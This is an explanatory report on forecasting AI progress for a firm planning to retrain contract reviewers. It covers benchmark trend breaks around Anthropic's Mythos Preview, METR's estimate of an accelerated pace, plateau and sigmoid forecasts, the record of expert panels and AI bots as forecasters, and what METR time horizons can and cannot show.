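Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The company scores its models on AECI, its own version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks. Before Mythos Preview, the company's best scores had risen along a nearly straight line.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document describing the model's tests), Anthropic measured the size of the break. It fitted a line to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and sold it to the public. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line, within the margin of error, so a downstream firm testing the newest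 Claude model it could buy would have seen nothing unusual.

It was much less clear what Mythos Preview meant for the rate of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's blog post from the following weeks, compares two of Anthropic's calculations, which place the change in trend at different models. If the change came at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it came at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The larger increase depends almost entirely on one model, so there is little reason to expect that rate to last. The blogger admitted having "completely failed to anticipate this" in an earlier forecast and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also treated the model as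 a single data point that a one-off rise in computing power might explain.

Time horizons showed much less of a jump. On 8 May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring that to 17.6 hours in two months, so METR's estimate was in line with that trend. But METR could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours, so it could easily have missed a real jump.

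Two outsiders had tried to predict METR's result. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) predicted 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* by fitting a line to the combined benchmark scores and METR time horizons of 14 reasoning-era models. The blogger converted the jump in Anthropic's index into doublings of the time horizon and got 87 hours, well outside METR's interval. METR's estimate is a minimum, so Donahue's may still turn out too low. Even so, a simple regression on the published scores gave an outsider a reasonable estimate a month before METR's, though the scores weren't available until the announcement.

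Mythos Preview's lead also varied with the task. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on its hacking skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding those flaws. A security firm that builds on these models would have been more surprised than Redmere was.

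Outsiders had some warning that a stronger model was coming, but not of how strong it would be. While the model was still in development, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both building significantly more capable systems. He expected much of the gain to come from bigger or better pretraining, the first stage of training. Leaked information described a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than Opus. Anthropic later credited human research for the advance and said it couldn't publish the details. No public data series would have predicted an advance of this kind, because it came mainly from a research result inside the company.

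Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on 9 June, so downstream firms had nine weeks between learning that such a model existed and being able to buy one. At the old rate of progress, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared in early September. If Fable 5 was equally good, customers got it about three months early rather than five.

Nine weeks is almost as long as the ten Redmere needs to test a replacement model, but Redmere could not start testing until June. It could have used the time to prepare its private test set and decide what to do if the new model passed, though nine weeks was too short to retrain its reviewers. It also did not know in April that a public version was coming so soon.

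### The faster pace since late 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It got its main public figure by dividing the slope of the company's AECI scores since October 2025 by the earlier slope. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR cautioned that overfitting to the benchmarks could have raised the estimate, and that the index may not reflect progress on less well-defined work.

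For Redmere, which can buy from whichever lab has the best model, progress across all labs matters more than progress at any one. METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 could be closer to the real change.

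Epoch AI's public index gives a rough check. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 154 points on 18 November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026. If Epoch AI kept the scale the same, the record rose 20 points in about a year, 1.4 times the 14 points a year it had reported in September. If the count starts ten days earlier, before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the previous record was 150.3 and the gain is nearly 24 points, or 1.7 times the September rate. Public data support an acceleration, but its size depends heavily on which release begins the count.

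METR thinks AI itself probably accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it has no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. It also thinks other factors contributed to the gains in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If that is right, an outsider tracking data centres and chip purchases would have missed the acceleration.

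There were public warnings in 2026. In May, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his METR colleagues disagreed. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's November report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

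In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean well below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

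Experts who followed the subject closely were surprised too. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Redmere's forecast for 2027 depends on whether the faster pace will last, or even increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why keeping it up could be hard. Better models come from more computing power and from software ideas that use that power more efficiently. If growth in computing power has not changed, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Suppose software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments:

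software progress ∝ √(researchers' work × experimental computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling software progress then takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers now need AI to multiply their work by roughly ten. The highest estimates in informal staff polls at Anthropic were close to that, at 12 times, but METR gave those polls little weight.

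By this argument, the pace will slow unless AI's help keeps growing. Cotra expects that help to grow, perhaps very rapidly, because each better model speeds up researchers further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot check the most important assumptions in Cotra's reasoning.

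### The plateau forecast of February 2026

Some researchers expected progress to level off instead. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. METR had dismissed sigmoids because its own fit put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

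A simple sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the curve's inflection point, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be higher than four and a half hours. Ge and colleagues used data only up to November. In December, before the paper's date, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, though with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

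Their main forecast came from a more careful model that multiplied two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When one technology levels off, another can keep overall growth looking exponential, and the plateau comes only after the last one matures. They put the inflection point for base models in November 2024, about when the press reported disappointing gains from scaling, and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

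In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months would have given only about 11 hours by then. The new tasks make this comparison imprecise, but the best models seem to have exceeded even the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic. *METR Time Horizons* had also forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing costs. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

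Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they judged curves on the same 15 models used to fit them, and that their two-part model had more adjustable parameters than METR's. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and described continued exponential growth as plausible. Like Epoch AI, they attributed the faster growth in 2024 to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues then assumed that no further breakthrough would follow. Mythos Preview and the faster pace at Anthropic suggest that at least one did, although outsiders cannot tell what it was.

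Their error shows that fitting a sigmoid to a few months of slightly slower growth can produce a confident date for a plateau that never arrives. If Redmere had put off retraining its reviewers in February because of their forecast, it would have lost most of a year.

### Jumps, or steps on a steep curve?

Labs improve their models continually but release them every few months, so outsiders see jumps even when progress inside the labs is smooth. At 14 points a year on the ECI, a gap of three or four months between records produces a jump of about four points. Most of the 2024 and 2025 jumps in the table are between three and six points. The main change in 2024 was that the trend became steeper. Even o1's gain of nearly six points was only about two points more than that steeper trend would give.

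Mythos Preview is harder to explain this way. By the blogger's reading of Anthropic's chart, it scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 after two months, when the trend implied a gain of a little over two. Part of the difference may come from comparing models in different tiers. If Mythos Preview belongs to a larger, more expensive tier, the gain comes from adding that tier, and later models of the old size can stay on the old trend, as Opus 4.7 did. Only firms that pay for the larger model would then see much of a jump.

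A single step and a lasting acceleration call for different forecasts, but at first they produce nearly the same scores. Suppose Mythos Preview was a step of 5.8 points and Anthropic's progress then continued at the old 13.6 points a year. The gain after *t* years is

5.8 + 13.6*t*

If progress had instead doubled to 27.2 points a year in April, with no step, the gain would be

27.2*t*

The two are equal when *t* is 0.43, about five months later. If each score is uncertain by about three points either way, the gap becomes visible only after nearly eight months, in early December 2026. Mowshowitz describes the same ambiguity in Anthropic's data as of November. With public models alone, a reader could still argue for one step at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and made that argument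 much weaker.

Redmere does not have the unreleased models' scores. With public data, it would have needed those eight months to tell a one-time jump from an acceleration, and then nine more months to retrain its reviewers.

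## How accurate have experts and forecasting tournaments been?

A fitted line needs months of scores to show a change of pace, but people can react to a single announcement, leak or product launch. A panel of good forecasters might therefore have warned Redmere earlier. Enough panel forecasts about AI now have known outcomes to test this.

When a well-calibrated forecaster calls something 10% likely, it happens about one time in ten, so a single miss proves little. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been too low, and many people in the field agree. A lot of the record supports that claim, but several forecasts were right or too high.

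### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The longest record comes from the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace surveyed machine-learning experts in 2016 and again in 2022 about when AI would pass a range of milestones. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence found the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, though progress was slower than the experts expected in game-playing and robotics and faster in language and programming. The 2022 answers were worse. A few months before ChatGPT came out, the experts thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily looked-up questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

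The December 2024 survey was off by much more. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to one of them. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

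Forecasts of events decades away are little use to a firm with a nine-month lead time. Benchmark contests come closer to Redmere's problem because forecasters have to predict a score on a specific date. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran one on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The entrants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They predicted the best scores in June 2022 on two hard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and MATH (high-school competition problems). They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

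Steinhardt had forecast even lower MATH scores than the superforecasters did, but he learned from the miss. The July 2023 results fell near the middle of his forecast range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Sarma and colleagues found that the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was also among the best calibrated over the two years. The Hypermind superforecasters' predictions were still too low in the second year.

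The largest test of that period was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen prices. Four concerned AI performance on tests. The table gives the probability each group put on what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

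| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models were behind all four results, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The experts did about two and a half times as well as the superforecasters on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. Neither group was slow to believe in new technology in general, since both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but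 the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is usually a good answer. A forecaster who has learned to expect little change will do well in most tournaments but badly on AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not outperform trend extrapolation.

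### The 2025 survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, began asking people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

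| Question | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
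| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Measurement problems make the two accurate forecasts less impressive. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, forecasters started from OpenAI's own score of 24% for o3, but Epoch AI measured about 19% for the same model and used its own measurements for the final result. The forecasters' starting figure was therefore about five points too high, and they expected too small a rise, so the errors cancelled out.

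The o3 announcement came while the survey was open, so comparing forecasts from before and after it shows how forecasters react to a jump. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above afterwards. One of Epoch AI's own writers overestimated by more, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. He later blamed the error on reading too much into o3.

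The forecasters' written explanations help explain the other misses. On Cybench, some respondents called the benchmark hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many also thought that labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters assumed that models would need to understand screenshots, which models did badly, but models could do much of the test without looking at the screen. OSWorld's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores don't measure quite the same thing.

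Respondents overestimated how high scores on SWE-bench Verified would go. They reasoned that labs train hard for this test and that scores usually climb fast once they reach 70%. Epoch AI thinks both arguments are sound and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%. Together, the models it has run have solved 87% of the problems. The overestimate is a reason for caution for a downstream firm that expects a model to score above 99.5% on its own tasks, because it happened on a benchmark where labs were trying hardest.

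Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, with an average of 81%, so the respondents judged their uncertainty well. For revenue, only 58% did.

Part of the revenue miss came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's growth of about 3.4 times to that figure gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated start explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year, faster than most respondents expected.

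### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters. It also polls members of the public. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the best model's 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

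The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all the progress expected over eight months had happened in three weeks. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so panellists could have known that METR had yet to measure a much stronger system.

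The panel also seems to have used an old growth rate. Its forecast has the 80% horizon growing from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR first reported in 2025. In January 2026, METR published faster doubling times of 131 and 89 days. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, these rates give about six and eleven hours by the end of December. Todd, a panel member, forecast six hours.

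The answers to a second question are even harder to reconcile with the trend. The median expert thought a model would not reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks until 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Together, the experts' two medians imply that growth would slow after 2026 to roughly one doubling every three years. That could happen, but nothing in METR's data up to then pointed to it. METR's 80% figures come from a curve that fits short and long tasks badly, so the panel's forecast for December may still miss because of METR's method more than because of the pace of AI progress.

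LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, has done worse. Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. That was well above the average forecast, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

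Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about score gains in percentage points instead of ratios, although a benchmark score that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

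### Forecasters who graded themselves

Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. Forecasters are usually criticized for underestimating AI progress, but when she reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she found that she had overestimated it on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where scores jumped about a week after she answered. She underestimated the three labs' revenue, which she had expected to reach only about $17 billion.

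She then forecast that the record on Epoch AI's index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, assuming growth of 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about four months of growth above her forecast. For the same date, she forecast revenue of $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

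Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon is the most instructive because she changed it. In January she gave a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she wrote that her guess would now be over 100 hours. In November the best public models were at up to 27 hours, so the January forecast so far looks much better than the revised one. The comparison is loose because METR had moved to harder tasks by then, while the March guess was about tasks like the old ones. But it suggests that a forecaster who has just seen a jump can revise too far.

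Cotra also listed things that AI probably would not do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd also underestimated progress here, because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

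The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a main estimate that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, but the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 measured predictions concerned computing power, and weighting all 15 equally raises the mean to 75%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

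By 2026 the gap had narrowed. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which would make the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low, with its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The group's expected dates have moved back and forth more than its record would suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, forecasts when a lab would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. During 2025 his median date drifted to late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the original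 forecast and thought it too fast, also moved its date earlier, but only from 2032 to 2031 (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Update*, 2026).

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to replacing engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. In August they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

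METR's report on Anthropic then overturned the forecast within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace a lab's human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of that before 2029. METR had no decisive evidence for the share of the speed-up it credited to AI, so the new dates depend partly on a guess about that share.

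These forecasters publish their numbers, check them and explain their changes, which few others do, so Redmere should not conclude that they are careless. But their expected dates follow the most recent few months of data and can move by a year or more between updates, which makes them a poor basis for a nine-month retraining plan.

### AI systems as forecasters

Redmere could ask an AI system for a forecast every week instead of waiting for a panel to meet. Since 2024, Metaculus has tested how well these systems forecast. It gives the same questions to a team of its ten best-performing bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

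Metaculus (2026) reports that the bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. The 95% interval for the spring score was −4.87 to 2.37, so the result was inconclusive. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Human professionals took the top four individual places. A larger team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a firm would do better to use a few good systems than to average everything available.

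Other contests have had similar results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that humans came first and second and an AI system third in the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with one of the bot makers, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

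The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and estimates how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. It says AI has not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professional forecasters used to have over AI, but that lead had almost vanished by the spring.

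Most of these questions have nothing to do with what the next model can do. Typical ones in the spring tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. In its standard prompt, Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for Tesla deliveries, but on AI benchmarks it biases the bots toward underestimating progress, as superforecasters did in 2022.

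Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Redmere's question in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built a test called CUSP from 4,760 published advances in eight fields, dated between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter were in AI, including records on public benchmarks. They asked six models about advances that came after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical route from four options 79% of the time, but it was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, no better than chance.

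All six models also guessed dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's median guess was six and a half months late, and only 36% of its guesses fell within a year of the true date. The models dated AI advances more accurately than advances in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

The forecasts look late partly because of the test's design. CUSP contains only advances made by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so every advance in its test came within about seven months after that. Even a forecaster with sensible, spread-out guesses would look late, because the test leaves out advances that took longer than expected. Wu and colleagues show that always guessing the average date beats every model, but a forecaster could not have known that average in advance.

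The study avoids this problem with a second set of questions, asked before anyone knew the answers. One was when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use test, would rise from 79.6% in April 2026 to 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and every model had predicted a later date. This result covers only one question, and the models in the study worked alone, while the best Metaculus bots combine several models with news searches. Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's predictions about 100 AI advances with people's. People correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52.5% of the time. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and some participants may have partly remembered the events.

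For now, Redmere has more reason to trust an AI system on questions like whether a lab will announce a legal product by October than on what the next model will score. Bots have caught up with professionals on questions similar to the first.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

How far ahead a forecaster looks makes a large difference. Suppose someone assumes that the time horizon doubles every *D′* months when it really doubles every *D* months. After *t* months, the real horizon divided by the forecast is

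2^(t/D − t/D′)

If forecasters assume that the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months and it actually doubles every four, the real horizon is 2.4 times the forecast after one year and 14.5 times after three. The same wrong assumption therefore produces a much larger error in a longer forecast. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament looked two or three years ahead, which made it a harsher test than the 2025 survey, so it is not surprising that its results look worse.

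One-year forecasts have still missed in both directions. The Hypermind superforecasters were far too low for 2022, and LEAP's members look too low for 2026. For 2025, the AI Digest respondents were about right on average, Cotra was too high on most benchmarks, and AI 2027 was too high on most of its measurable predictions. At two years or more, nearly all the AI capability forecasts that have resolved were too low. But there are few of them, and most cover a single period when language models improved faster than almost anyone expected.

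A benchmark's starting score also affects whether forecasters underestimate or overestimate progress. MATH started at 7% and FrontierMath at 2%, and people tend to expect small gains from such low scores. SWE-bench Verified started above 70%, and people expected scores to keep rising to nearly 100%. A firm forecasting results on its own test set should expect to underestimate gains when a model passes a few of the tasks and overestimate them when it passes most.

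Forecasts of AI's effects outside the lab have had mixed accuracy. Most revenue forecasts were too low, including those from the AI Digest respondents, Cotra, AI 2027 and LEAP's superforecasters. The superforecasters expected the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it passed that level by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the frontier labs may be the exception. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when the figure was about 0.6%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

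Revenue is the most relevant of these to Redmere because it measures what customers will pay the labs for. If revenue keeps exceeding forecasts, customers may also start buying contract review from the labs sooner than a panel expects.

The choice of panel can affect a forecast more than the year being forecast. At the start of 2025, AI Digest's readers expected the best FrontierMath score to be 40% by that December. That summer, most of LEAP's panel expected less than 32% by December 2026. The readers' forecast was nearly exact, while the more distinguished panel's was far too low. The readers were unusually bullish about AI, but the survey gives no reason to listen only to bullish people. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse than the rest, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

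Superforecasters have changed too. In 2022 they gave less than half the probability that experts did to the AI progress that later occurred. In LEAP's eighth wave, their median date for eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'. Any fixed correction that Redmere had learned from the 2022 results, such as doubling superforecasters' probabilities, would now be out of date.

Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Adding up to a year to the timelines of their six-month predictions gave good forecasts over the past 18 months. Leaders know about models that panels can't see, but they also gain from sounding confident. The rule has been tested over only one unusually fast period.

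Redmere could use these records to set a range instead of relying on one panel. For a public benchmark a year away, it could extend the recent trend for the fast case and use the median forecast of a panel such as LEAP for the slow case. If it had done this in April 2026 for the 80% time horizon, the slow case would have been 3.4 hours and the fast case between six and eleven. By May the horizon had almost reached 3.4 hours, so Redmere would have had reason to plan for the fast case.

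## Does a rising benchmark score show which tasks will be automated?

If Redmere knew for certain that the best 80% time horizon would reach ten hours by next autumn, it would know a lot about software tasks but little about whether a model could approve a routine supplier agreement alone. To judge that, a firm can look at how long the task takes people, whether a program can check the result, how exposed the occupation looks, how models do on samples of paid work, or which abilities the task demands. Each of these has some predictive value, but they rarely predict the date a firm needs.

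### Task length

Models do worse on longer tasks on average, and METR's curve relies on that. But GPT-5 reliably completed some tasks near its time horizon and reliably failed others that took people about as long, so something other than length decided the outcome. Nguyen and Fithian therefore advise reading a time horizon alongside diagnostic plots, which show how well the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for models.

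A firm that needs reliable work also has to wait longer than the headline horizon suggests. METR calculates the horizon at any success rate *p* from the 50% horizon *h*:

h_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

As before, β sets how steeply success falls with length, but here it applies to natural logarithms. At 80% success, the bracket equals a quarter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post relaying METR's results, reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio between them is about 5.5, which makes β about 0.8. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was at least 5.2. If the ratio stays in that range, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about 2.4 doublings, or nearly nine months at the current pace. A nine-month error would use up all the time Redmere needs to retrain its reviewers.

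The same formula gives GPT-5 a 99.5% horizon of about 12 seconds, which is absurd for a model that completed some two-hour tasks on every attempt. The curve therefore can't be used to estimate horizons at such high reliability. METR expects the true horizons there to follow a similar trend to the others, but Redmere can't forecast a date from that growth rate because it has no starting level.

Length can also make a job look harder to automate than it is. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. A contract with 40 clauses might take one of Redmere's reviewers three hours, but much of that time goes on 40 separate checks of under five minutes each, which a model with a short horizon could do. Reviewing the contract is a long task only where clauses interact, for example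 when a liability cap makes sense only in light of an insurance requirement 20 pages later.

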